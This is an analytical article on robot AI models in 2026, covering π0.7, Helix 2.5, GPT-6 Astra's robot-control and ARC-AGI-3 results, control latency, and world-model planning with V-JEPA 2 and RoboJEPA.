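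Physical Intelligence ran the task in three ways. First, the robot was told only to load the sweet potato. It made a few false starts and completed only part of the job, according to *π0.7* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper. Next, a person coached it with commands such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato", and it did much better. Finally, the team trained a second model on records of several coaching sessions so that it could give the commands instead of a person. The robot could then do the task alone about as well as it had with a coach, although nobody had demonstrated the movements. The test scores opening the air fryer, picking up the potato, putting it in and closing the air fryer. It doesn't score switching the air fryer on, and the robot doesn't cook the potato.

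Accounts differ on how new the task was. Physical Intelligence had not collected any demonstrations of it and kept the robot's attempts at such tests out of the training data. After a long search, the team found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer in a home, and some recordings made with a different robot arm in DROID, a public dataset. It describes these recordings as "quite different" from what its robot did. But The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in the DROID video, the arm opens an air fryer's drawer and places a bottle inside. Together with the recordings of closing, this means the training data contains nearly the whole task, with a bottle instead of a potato.

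Ai and colleagues concede that, with so much data, they cannot be certain which tasks are new. They argue that compositional generalization means "remixing" known skills, and that it makes little practical difference to a user whether a skill is new or a new combination of old ones. That is a reasonable defence of the term, but the difference matters for predicting where the robot will fail. If the robot needs a close match in the data, it will do well with common appliances and badly with unusual ones, and the buyer cannot tell in advance which appliances it will handle well.

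In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers trained one version of π0.7 without the 20% of the robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. The first version did much worse on short, unfamiliar tasks, so variety matters more than quantity alone. However, the most varied recordings are also the most likely to include close matches for an unusual test. A more direct experiment would remove every recording of an air fryer, retrain the model and repeat the test.

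The claim has better support elsewhere. The microwave task reversed a sequence that the team had recorded in only one direction, and the UR5e test used a known skill on a robot that had never performed it. π0.7 also managed some short, unfamiliar jobs without coaching, such as pressing the plunger of a French press and wiping a pair of headphones. The term is fair for these short actions. In the longer kitchen tasks, though, the person giving the instructions did the hardest part of the composition, which was deciding what steps π0.7 should carry out and in what order.

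### Helix 2.5 in thirty homes

The American company Figure has tested a more limited kind of generality on a larger scale. On 17 September 2026 its chief executive, Brett Adcock, announced Helix 2.5, a model for the company's humanoid robot. Adcock (2026) wrote that Figure had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that the robot worked in them "without any new training". It tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that it completed the task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version without the same pretraining.

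The Chinese technology news service 腾讯科技 explains in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* that the robot had to put away all of the 13 to 15 toys in a living room, and that a towel had to be fully folded and in its basket. The robot got no partial credit, and a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety. 爱范儿, another Chinese outlet, reports in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) a total of 237 successes in 420 trials, with blind judging. The sample is much larger than in most robot tests.

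The test was "zero-shot" only in that the homes and objects were new to the robot, and Figure had already trained it to do all three chores elsewhere. The test therefore measures generality across settings but provides almost no evidence about generality across tasks or instructions, the strengths that Physical Intelligence claims for π0.7.

Helix 2.5 also departs from the usual way of training a VLA. Its predecessor, Helix 02, started from a pretrained vision-language model. Helix 2.5 started from random weights, and Figure pretrained it entirely on Index, its collection of recordings of people doing everyday activities. More than 90,000 people contribute each week, adding about 35 minutes of recordings every second, according to Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*. At that rate, Index grows by about 50,000 hours a day. None of the tested chores made up more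 than 1.9% of Index, but 1.9% of a single day's recordings could be more than 900 hours of people making beds or folding towels.

The rise from 9% to 56% is a fair measure of what Index adds to a model with no other pretraining, because the two versions had the same design and the same training on the chores. It doesn't show that recordings of people are better than images and text from the web, because the weaker version started from random weights, and *Open X-Embodiment* found that robot models that start that way usually do very badly. Comparing Helix 2.5 with Helix 02 is more informative on this point, though less controlled. With half as much training data for the chores, Helix 2.5 had about the same success rate in 30 unfamiliar homes as Helix 02 had in a single place where Figure had collected data beforehand.

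This success casts some doubt on the strong claim, because it suggests that a robot can learn to transfer physical skills to new homes without first learning from text and captioned pictures. But three fixed chores require very little language. A robot that has to work out which of two reddish cups a person means would probably still need that earlier training.

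## One model for everything, or a planner above a movement model

In the air-fryer test, π0.7 did well only when a coach, either a person or a second model, gave it step-by-step instructions. Many robot systems always divide the work this way, so that a language model plans the steps and a separate movement model carries them out. Engineers had little choice when language models nearly always failed to control robots directly. But in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra outscored 40 specialised robot models on a large simulated test of handling objects, without a separate movement model. Some researchers now expect a single general model to replace both the planner and the movement model.

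### Three ways to fetch a cup

Suppose the red cup is lying on its side behind the kettle, and its owner asks for it.

Google's SayCan (April 2022) gives a language model a fixed list of skills that the robot has already learned, such as "go to the counter" and "pick up the cup". The language model estimates how likely each skill is to be a useful next step. A separate network, which receives the camera image, estimates how likely the robot is to complete that skill from where it is. The software multiplies the two estimates and runs the skill with the highest product:

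score = P(useful next step | request, steps so far) × P(success | camera image)

If the robot is across the room, "pick up the cup" might score 0.6 for usefulness but only 0.1 for success, for a product of 0.06. "Go to the counter" might score 0.3 and 0.9, so it wins with 0.27. The language model's general knowledge improves the choice, such as the knowledge that a placemat makes a poor rag for cleaning up a spill (Williams, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, 2026).

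Very little information passes between the language model and the skills. Choosing one of 64 skills conveys 6 bits, the equivalent of six yes-or-no answers. The language model never receives the picture, so it can't signal to the grasping skill that the cup is on its side or that the kettle is in the way. If the list has no skill for moving a kettle, the robot can't continue.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 (September 2025) uses ordinary language instead of a list. A reasoning model analyzes the scene, makes a plan, calls software tools if needed, and sends instructions to a VLA. The VLA can also write out its reasoning between movements, and it controls several kinds of robot without further training for each. A newer version of the reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2 (July 2026), processes live video and tracks the task's progress, so it is more likely to detect that the cup has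 slipped.

The planner can now output an instruction such as "move the kettle aside, then pick up the red cup by its handle", but this doesn't specify the position of the handle or the width of the gap behind the kettle. The VLA has to work these out again from its own images, and it may choose the wrong reddish cup even though the planner had identified the right one. π0.7's subgoal images are meant to pass down some of the information that words leave out.

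GPT-6 Astra, a general model, chooses the gripper's positions itself. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave it three camera images at each turn, the positions of the grippers and joints, and a text record of the attempt so far. Astra had to reply with a target position, angle or opening for one or both grippers, or give up. Software with no learned components rejected impossible targets, worked out the joint movements by geometry, and reported how far each gripper ended up from its target.

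In this design, the network that works out which cup the owner wants also decides where the gripper goes, so no information is lost between a planner and a separate movement model. However, Astra gets no new images until each movement is over, keeps images from only the last two turns, and receives no depth or force measurements.

A small comparison on one two-armed robot suggests that restricting a model to a fixed list of movements can greatly reduce its success rate. Toropov (2026) reports in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* that Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts at selecting objects when it controlled the arms directly, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When Astra instead chose among predefined movements from text descriptions, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts, even though the test was easier. Both Astra setups used the same model, so its reasoning ability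 can't explain the difference between them.

### Astra on RoboDojo

The large test that Astra led is called RoboDojo. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, describe 42 simulated tasks for a pair of robot arms, in five groups:

- Generalisation tasks vary the lighting, background and objects, and add up to 25 pieces of clutter.
- Precision tasks include fitting tubes into narrow holes.
- Long-horizon tasks require many steps that depend on one another.
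- Memory tasks depend on something that is no longer visible, such as an object that has left on a conveyor belt.
- Open tasks have goals that are missing from the training data, although the skills they need appear there in other contexts.

Each model makes 50 attempts at every task, or 2,100 in total. The overall result is the average of the five groups' results, so a group with many tasks doesn't dominate it. Chen and colleagues supply 100 demonstrations for each of the 34 tasks outside the open group. When they published the benchmark in July 2026, the best of 30 robot models succeeded in 8.8% of attempts, compared with 76.0% for three expert teleoperators.

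By 10 September the best public robot model, DM0.5, had reached a success rate of 19.3%. Zhang and colleagues then ran Astra without doing any robot training themselves, and it scored 22.5%. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Group | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5 | 11.0 | 87.8 |
| Precision | 4.0 | 16.8 | 64.0 |
| Long-horizon | 8.3 | 19.5 | 74.3 |
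| Memory | 38.7 | 47.4 | 74.3 |
| Open | 31.0 | 2.1 | 79.8 |
| Average | 22.5 | 19.3 | 76.0 |

Astra's lead depends on the open group, whose tasks come without demonstrations. Including such tasks is reasonable in a test of generality. On the other four groups, DM0.5 averages 23.7% and Astra 20.4%, which is remarkably close given that Astra's rivals had 100 demonstrations for each task. But Astra's prompt also gave it some help that its rivals lacked. It described each task and how the benchmark scores it, and included general advice such as using the idle arm's camera to inspect the work area.

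The results for single tasks are more extreme. Astra arranged blocks to make the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, while no public robot model exceeded 4.7%. It built a tower in only 2% of attempts, compared with 78.7% for the best robot model. In one attempt, it knocked over the existing tower while reaching for the next block. The gap between understanding and control is especially clear in a mahjong task. Astra could pick out the tile that matched its opponent's, but it failed all 50 attempts, while the best robot model succeeded in 90%.

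Astra's good results don't mean that language models in general can control robots. With the same control software, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% of attempts and DeepSeek-Flash in 1.9%. Astra also didn't learn readily from examples. In 340 matched tests, seeing one demonstration of the task lowered its overall success rate.

By 1 October, Astra had lost first place, and Williams was describing it as having "briefly" led the benchmark. Newer language models have since done well on a wider set of tests. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several benchmarks into one index. On 23 November, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first on that index and Claude Fable 5.2 second, ahead of every dedicated robot model.

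### Results on real robots

A model that succeeds in simulation may still fail with real objects. RoboDojo's separate real-robot test uses different tasks, and the best model in July completed 12.8% of them, while the human experts completed them all. Zhang and colleagues used simulation for their main comparison partly because unsafe movements had damaged equipment in their real-robot tests.

In early trials on real robot arms, Astra was also much better at rough placement than at precise contact. The Chinese technology publication 机器之心 reports in *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) that Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20. The bowl allows several centimetres of error, far more than the close-fitting slot.

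Two months later, GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 41.2% of attempts on Ember-0, a test of 16 tasks with a real two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra had succeeded in 19.6%, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The robotics company XDOF runs the test and repeats every task 30 times. GPT-6.2 Astra tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, two tasks that no earlier model had completed. Other models had failed all 143 valid attempts at the T-shirt task.

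Astra's results vary so much between tasks that no single test settles how good it is. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (October 2026) argues that the first studies each focused on particular benchmarks or settings and gave only a partial account of what Astra can do.

### Whether a movement model still helps

Astra can also supervise a movement model instead of replacing it. The robotics company Galbot compared the two arrangements in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). Under direct control, Astra chose the gripper targets. Under hybrid control, the movement model π0.5 proposed 50 steps at a time, and Astra either let up to 15 of them run or substituted a correction of up to five steps.

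On ten RoboDojo tasks with five attempts each, direct control succeeded in 26% of attempts and hybrid control in 48%. Based on its published results, π0.5 alone would have scored about 16% on the same mix of tasks. Astra supplied only 14% of the steps in the hybrid runs, so small corrections seem to have made a large difference. For example, Astra could direct a movement toward the right object, or detect that the task was unfinished and continue.

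The advantage disappeared on RoboLab, a set of mostly simple one-armed tasks. Direct control succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts, hybrid control in 46 and π0.5 alone in 18. The difference between the first two could be chance, but π0.5 clearly added nothing. π0.5 had been trained on the RoboDojo tasks but not on the RoboLab ones. The result was the opposite for robot hands with fingers. On hanging up a mug, scored out of 100 with partial credit, direct control got 4, π0.5 alone got 62 and the two together got 82. A movement model is most useful when the contact is difficult and the model was trained on it.

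*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026), an earlier Anthropic study, found that a VLA usually did worse on simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, when a language model supervised it. The strongest supervisors improved the result only on tasks that the VLA could not do by itself. When the language models controlled the arm directly, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of the tasks, far fewer than when they supervised a VLA.

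Simple arithmetic shows how both studies can be right. Let p be the movement model's success rate alone, s the share of its successes that the supervisor spoils, and r the share of its failures that the supervisor rescues. Together they succeed at a rate of

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)r

A supervisor that spoils 20% of a movement model's successes and rescues 40% of its failures would raise a 16% success rate to 46%, but lower a 90% rate to 76%. Galbot had deliberately chosen mostly tasks on which π0.5 does badly, so there were many failures to rescue. As movement models improve, a supervisor has to intervene more selectively to remain useful.

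### Physical tasks as computer software

Aggarwal and Welleck make the most ambitious argument for one model. Their computer-use agent entered four research competitions by operating physical scenes as software. Each competition uses its own measure, scored from 0 to 100.

| Competition | Task | Place | Score | Best other entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSUN3D | Select a part to handle, such as a drawer handle, in a 3D scan | 1st | 25.88 | 21.45 |
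| MeViSv2-Text | Select moving objects in a video from a description | 2nd | 86.72 | 90.81 |
| DialNav | Reach a place by asking a guide for directions | 3rd | 65.26 | – |
| VLNVerse | Reach a place described in words, in a 3D scene | 6th | 87.30 | 90.70 |

These are good results for an agent not designed for the competitions. In VLNVerse, it followed the reference routes more closely than all but two of the 74 entries. In the video contest, it gained its place partly by recognising when nothing matched the description, which it did 88.9% of the time.

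Aggarwal and Welleck conclude that skills learned on software, such as pointing and exploring, already carry over to physical tasks. Their results support this for choosing a target or a route, but the specialist models in the software did more than draw outlines. In OpenSUN3D, one that had been trained on the competition's underlying dataset also proposed parts to select. In the video contest, another tracked the chosen objects from frame to frame. These two entries, which took the two highest places, are closer to a planner above specialist models than to a single model.

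The navigation entries needed no such outlines, so they are better evidence for the general agent. But the agent moved a viewpoint through stored or simulated scenes, where each key press moves it by exactly the chosen amount. The software had no equivalent of slipping wheels or sticking doors.

In the same paper's movement test, a plain vision-language model controlled movement without the specialist. The model, Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters, succeeded in 56% of attempts, compared with 59% for π0.5. Aggarwal and Welleck expect action heads to be temporary, like the separate models that once located buttons for computer-use agents.

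Qwen3.5 and π0.5 were each tested on 1,000 unseen cases. The standard error of the difference is therefore about 2 percentage points, so the small lead of π0.5 may be due to chance. The test was also narrow, with only two tasks, both in one simulation of packing a gift box. Qwen3.5 is roughly three times the size of π0.5, and the larger network may have compensated for the missing action head. A stronger test would use models of equal size on real tasks where a few millimetres matter.

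Aggarwal and Welleck expect a single model even if robots with many motors still need an action head or some other special format. This makes their forecast hard to refute, because almost any robot system with a large model at its centre could count as confirming it. It also means their disagreement with VLA builders is smaller than it sounds, since π0.7 already attaches an action head to a general vision-language model.

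### The delay problem

While a robot pauses to think, its surroundings may keep moving. An object sliding along a counter at half a metre a second moves one metre during a two-second pause. Aggarwal and Welleck's plain model takes about 400 milliseconds to write an action, and in that time the object moves about 20 cm. Either distance is enough to make a gripper miss if the model aims at the object's position in its last image.

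The model can aim ahead of a moving object, and this works well while the object keeps the same speed. If the object unexpectedly slows at a constant rate a, the aim will be off by ½at² after a delay t. A slowdown of 0.2 metres per second squared causes an error of 40 cm after two seconds but only 1.6 cm after 400 milliseconds, so reducing the delay to a fifth reduces the error to a twenty-fifth. Aiming ahead doesn't help if a person picks up the object during the delay.

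Two seconds is also optimistic for Astra on hard problems. In a simulated walking test by Galbot, 30 seconds of movement took 250 calls to the model, which averaged 39.86 seconds each, or about two and three-quarter hours in total. The simulator paused the physics during each call, but a real robot would have fallen over during the first one. According to 机器之心, one attempt to have Astra walk a four-legged robot at 50 commands a second lasted five seconds because the model was too slow.

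Faster models would shorten the delay. OpenAI already offers a fast mode for Astra at up to twice the speed for twice the price, but halving a two-second pause still lets the object slide 50 cm. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot's joints requires about 83 commands a second, while the language models they tested produced 0.2 to 0.4 without reasoning, so those models would have to become 200 to 400 times faster. An arm bolted to a bench doesn't need to balance and can wait between movements, so slow models could be usable for some laboratory and light factory work much sooner.

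The 400-millisecond model is fast partly because it is small, and it needed 1,000 demonstrations of its two tasks. Astra needed no demonstrations on RoboDojo, but it is large and slow. Nobody has yet shown a model that combines Astra's breadth with the small model's speed, so the 400-millisecond model is limited evidence that the problem is nearly solved.

Another way to handle a slow model is to use longer action chunks. If a model takes two seconds to respond, it can output two seconds of movement at once so that the arm doesn't have to stop. This works for lifting a cup from a still counter, but chunks already slow the robot's reactions, and longer chunks slow them further. With a two-second chunk and a two-second response, the robot can take up to four seconds to react to a change.

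The third reply is to put a small, fast model on the robot and let the large model guide it. This also addresses an objection about losing the internet connection, which Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, raised with Williams. Astra is far too large to run on a robot, so a robot that relied on it alone would stop working whenever the connection failed. A local model could at least put the cup down safely. But anyone who gives this reply concedes much of the case for a single model, because it brings back the movement model and the hand-off between the two.

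A language model can also write a control program in advance. The program then reads the sensors and drives the motors at full speed, without waiting for the model. Berman and colleagues found that several models could keep a simulated four-legged robot balanced this way for nearly two seconds, though many of the same models did badly when they controlled the motors directly. But none of the models got a humanoid to stand up from the floor.

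Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) lets models use this method. Each model practises five times on each of ten tasks with a simulated humanoid and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. The model must therefore store what it has learned as reusable text and programs, which is much harder than remembering the movements for one room.

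### Will one model take over?

Roboticists have different views on how far the general models will go. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that a single large model could plausibly be very good at both reasoning and action. Shen doesn't expect Astra to "just take over everything", because it is slow and reacts poorly to sudden changes. Haoxiang You of Yale said that Astra is "not very useful" now but that its abilities have shocked people in the field. Their statements are compatible, since Zhang was talking about what is possible and the other two mainly about Astra as it was in September.

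The rate of improvement favours Zhang, though the headline figures are easy to misread. Playground's index gives each model a rating, and a lead of d points corresponds to odds of 10^(d/400) to 1 of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra is about 800 points ahead of π0, which gives odds of roughly 100 to 1. These odds measure how often it would score higher, not how many more tasks it completes, so a model that always beat π0 by a single percentage point would also have very high odds.

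On a real-robot version of RoboDojo, the best language model finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 in model charges. Playground calculates that if the pace of improvement since September continued for a year, the best model would finish nine in ten, taking three minutes and $12 for each. At the slower pace of the last two years, it would finish about a quarter. The optimistic forecast is based on less than three months of data, and much of the gain in that period came from two models released eight days apart.

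Across 21 language models, those that are better at programming generally control robots better, as one would expect if robot control were a by-product of general ability. But GPT-6.2 Astra's robot-control rating is 382 points higher than its programming scores predict, and Claude Fable 5.2's is 190 points higher. Playground believes that the companies have begun to fine-tune their models for robots, but concedes that public results can't establish the cause.

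If that is right, Aggarwal and Welleck's single model is coming from training on robot data, and the distinction between a general model and a VLA is fading. The newest scores would also be weaker evidence that skill with text, images and screens turns into physical skill without such training. OpenAI and Anthropic could settle the question by disclosing how much robot data they used.

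## Coping with unfamiliar worlds

Robot data helps most with situations like those it contains, but homes present many unfamiliar ones. Suppose the red cup is in a cupboard without a handle, and nobody has shown the robot how to open one. The robot could experiment by pulling at the edge of the door, sliding it and pushing it until a push makes it spring open, and then apply what it learned to the next cupboard. Alternatively, it could use a world model to predict the result of each movement and choose one that should open the door.

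Agents became very good at the experimental approach in simple games during 2026. Planning with a world model works on real robot arms, but it is slow. The robots also still fail most attempts at longer tasks unless a person breaks the task into stages.

### Working out the rules of a game

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The games come without instructions, so an agent has to find out what its controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the games require only the basic knowledge that people share, and people can solve all of them.

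An agent could win many games by trying everything, so the score depends on both whether it finishes and how many actions it takes. To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. If three players finish a level in 20, 30 and 70 actions, the baseline is 30, and an agent that needs 60 is half as efficient. Leaving out players who never finished makes the baseline somewhat harder to beat.

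When ARC Prize launched its interactive reasoning benchmark, the highest score among leading models was Claude Opus 4.6's 0.50%, as Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter designed for OpenAI's models. In a run with the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games.

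While working out a game, Astra keeps notes on where objects are, which rules it has inferred and what it plans to do next, in a shorthand it makes up for each game. In the entry "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", P is the player's position and "empty" means the player is carrying nothing.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added the rules of combat and a model of how the patrols move. Another program compared the predictions with what happened. Astra had in effect written its own world model, made of explicit rules instead of learned numbers. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

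An agent can play this way without a leading commercial model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, that ran on a single graphics card without internet access. Its agents test guesses about a game's rules with short batches of actions, then save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files. The test games never change the model's weights, so everything it learns about a game is in those files and in the text it is currently processing. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's 2026 competition, which is separate from the leaderboard that lists Astra.

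### What OpenAI's adapter kept

In the standard harness, only the notes the model chooses to write carry over from one request to the next. The adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests. When the conversation grows too long, the adapter condenses the earlier part, which is called compaction.

OpenAI had argued for this arrangement in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at puzzle games. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with retained reasoning and compaction.

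Critics saw the difference as a reason to discount the higher score, as in Constantin's (2026) article for The Next Web, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. This objection is only partly fair. The adapter preserves the model's own work and doesn't explain the games to it, and human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The adapter also doesn't account for the rise from below 1% to 62.7%, because Astra reached that score without it.

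ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in both harnesses. The table gives the scores in per cent.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Effort hardly affected the score with the adapter, but without it the score mostly rose with effort, perhaps because the model had to work out the situation again from its notes and more thinking helped. If the setting in the last row really turns hidden reasoning off, the adapter had little reasoning to preserve, yet it still raised the score by more than 60 points. Much of the gain may therefore come from keeping the record of the game itself. Runs with the adapter also cost less at every level of effort, at $17,000 to $23,000 each compared with $26,000 to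 $50,000 without it.

Both numbers are useful, and ARC Prize now reports them both. The standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games in it. The adapter is closer to how a customer would use the model.

The argument became heated because of OpenAI's claims about Astra. At the launch, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that the "AGI era" had arrived, as TechRepublic reported. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9% score. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The two organisations also define AGI differently. ARC Prize defines it as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. OpenAI's definition concerns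 economically valuable work, which puzzle games don't measure. EconoTimes points out that OpenAI gave no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of such work.

GPT-6.2 Astra has since become the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal (2026) adds in *ARC Prize 2026* that it did so with the adapter. Tufa Labs won the competition for systems that run offline with a score of 72.56%.

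ARC Prize gives a good reason for caution about what these scores mean outside the games. The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and one failed test is enough to rule out a guess. In a kitchen, the same action can have different results. If a push opens the cupboard only 80% of the time because the gripper sometimes slips, one failed push rules out very little. Even two failures in a row would happen 4% of the time when the guess is correct. Experiments in a kitchen can also cause damage.

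### Choosing actions by their predicted results

A robot that can predict the result of a movement can test some movements without making them. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) show how this works on real robot arms in *V-JEPA 2*. Their system, developed at Meta, first learned from more than a million hours of internet video. It then learned the effects of a robot's movements from less than 62 hours of recordings, which included failed attempts and were not labelled by task or success.

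The person gives the robot a picture of the desired result instead of an instruction. A vision encoder turns the current camera image into a list of features, z, and the goal picture into another list, z_g. A predictor, P, estimates what the features will be after a series of movements a₁ to a_T that starts from the gripper's current state, s. The software then looks for the movements that minimise

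‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁

The vertical bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. The robot chooses the actions whose predicted end state is closest to the goal.

Suppose, for simplicity, that an image has only two features. The current image gives (8, 6) and the goal picture, in which the gripper is beside the cup, gives (2, 6). The software considers three movements:

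| Movement | Predicted features | Distance from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm left | (5, 6) | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| 5 cm right | (11, 6) | 9 + 0 = 9 |
| 5 cm left and 5 cm down | (5, 2) | 3 + 4 = 7 |

The robot moves left. If the next image gives (6, 6) instead of the predicted (5, 6), the software plans again from (6, 6), so the error doesn't carry over into the next prediction.

The real system compares about 360,000 numbers per image and can't try every possible movement. It starts with 800 random candidates, keeps the best ones, generates new candidates similar to those, and repeats this ten times. It needs to plan again after every movement because its predictions are only roughly right. In one test, the correct movement was 10 cm to one side, but the predicted distance from the goal was smallest for a movement of about 5 cm. The direction was right, so the robot could still reach the goal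 in several steps.

Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. It picked up a cup and put it in a new place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, an imitation-learning model fine-tuned on the same dataset, succeeded in 15% and 10% of attempts. Each figure covers only 20 attempts, but the gap is too large to be chance. The test was easier than it sounds, though, because a person had already divided the task into stages by giving the robot three pictures in turn, which showed the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place.

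Without those stages, the software would have had to plan much further ahead. This is difficult because each prediction builds on the previous one, so errors accumulate, and because the number of possible plans grows exponentially. With ten options at each step, there are 100 two-step plans and 10 billion ten-step plans. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked.

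### Predicting pixels or features

Zhu divides world models of this kind into those that predict the next observation, such as a camera image, and those that predict a more abstract representation of it. A model that predicts pixels has to predict every visible detail of the scene, including the exact position of every leaf on a tree outside the window. V-JEPA 2 predicts only features, so it can leave out unpredictable details that don't affect the cup.

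V-JEPA 2 learns these features by predicting them for parts of a video that the training software hides. Zhu explains that an encoder could make these predictions perfectly accurate by giving the same features for every image, but the features would then be useless. To avoid this, V-JEPA 2 takes the target features from a second copy of the encoder, which changes slowly to follow the first. Training errors do not adjust this copy directly.

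The main advantage is speed. Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, NVIDIA's video generator, which they had adapted to predict the effects of robot movements. On the same graphics card, V-JEPA 2 planned one movement in 16 seconds and Cosmos in four minutes. V-JEPA 2 also considered ten times as many candidate movements, so it evaluated about 150 times as many per second. In one of the laboratories, it moved the cup successfully in 80% of attempts, while Cosmos never did. Cosmos might have done better with more candidates, but a robot that took even longer to decide would be impractical. Even V-JEPA 2 needs almost five minutes to plan the 18 movements that the test allowed for picking up and placing an object.

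The drawback of predicting features rather than pixels is that people and ordinary software cannot read the predictions, as *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) notes. If a pixel model predicts that a cup will fall, an engineer can see that in the generated video, but a list of features needs another network to translate it.

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), a newer system from Meta, applies the feature method with more data and computing power. It uses 6,692 hours of recorded robot actions from 12 kinds of robot, over 100 times as much as V-JEPA 2 used, and its predictors have up to 8 billion parameters. The planning rule is the same, but the robot gets only one picture, showing the finished task. The table gives success rates in per cent on a real arm, with Physical Intelligence's π0.5 for reference.

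| Task | RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 67 | 5 |
| Lift an object | 50 | 0 |
| Pick up and place | 27 | 53 |

Zholus and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison, since π0.5 received written instructions and had been fine-tuned on data from this type of robot setup. They suspect that it failed at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in that data. A robot that plans towards a picture doesn't depend on the wording of an instruction, but a person who wants the red cup would have to supply a picture of the cup already delivered. The researchers made their goal pictures by placing the object by hand and running the robot through a set movement.

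Larger predictors made better predictions and also controlled robots better. Zholus and colleagues found that the prediction error L depends on training compute C as

L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

where A, α and γ are constants that the researchers fit to the results, and E is the error that would remain however much computing they added. A curve based on models with up to 2 billion parameters predicted the errors of the larger ones to within 0.0015. Abilities also appeared in a regular order in simulation. Models learned to move the gripper first, then to hold an object while moving, then to reach around an obstacle, and only the models with the most training could push an object towards a target.

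The largest models on the same curve are already close to E, so the researchers expect further progress to require more, and more varied, robot data. Planning several steps takes several seconds, even on multiple processors. This is much faster than the 16 seconds needed for a single step on one card, but still far too slow for tasks such as catching a falling cup.

### Practising in games and generated worlds

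Agents can also practise in world models. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 creates a world from a written description or a picture, and a user can move around in it with a keyboard and mouse as the model generates each new view. Because it predicts pixels, it suits agents that learn from what is on a screen.

One such agent is SIMA 2, a small Gemini model that Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025, *SIMA 2*) trained on three research environments and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky, Valheim and Goat Simulator 3. The agent sees the same screen as a human player and has no access to the game's internal data. It writes its key presses and mouse movements as text, along with its reasoning and its replies to the user. The team first trained it on recordings of people playing, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that software could check.

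In the games it had trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and nearly as often as experienced players. The players had the same time limits as the agent, some as short as three seconds, and did better without those limits. SIMA 2 was weakest in fast-moving activities such as combat.

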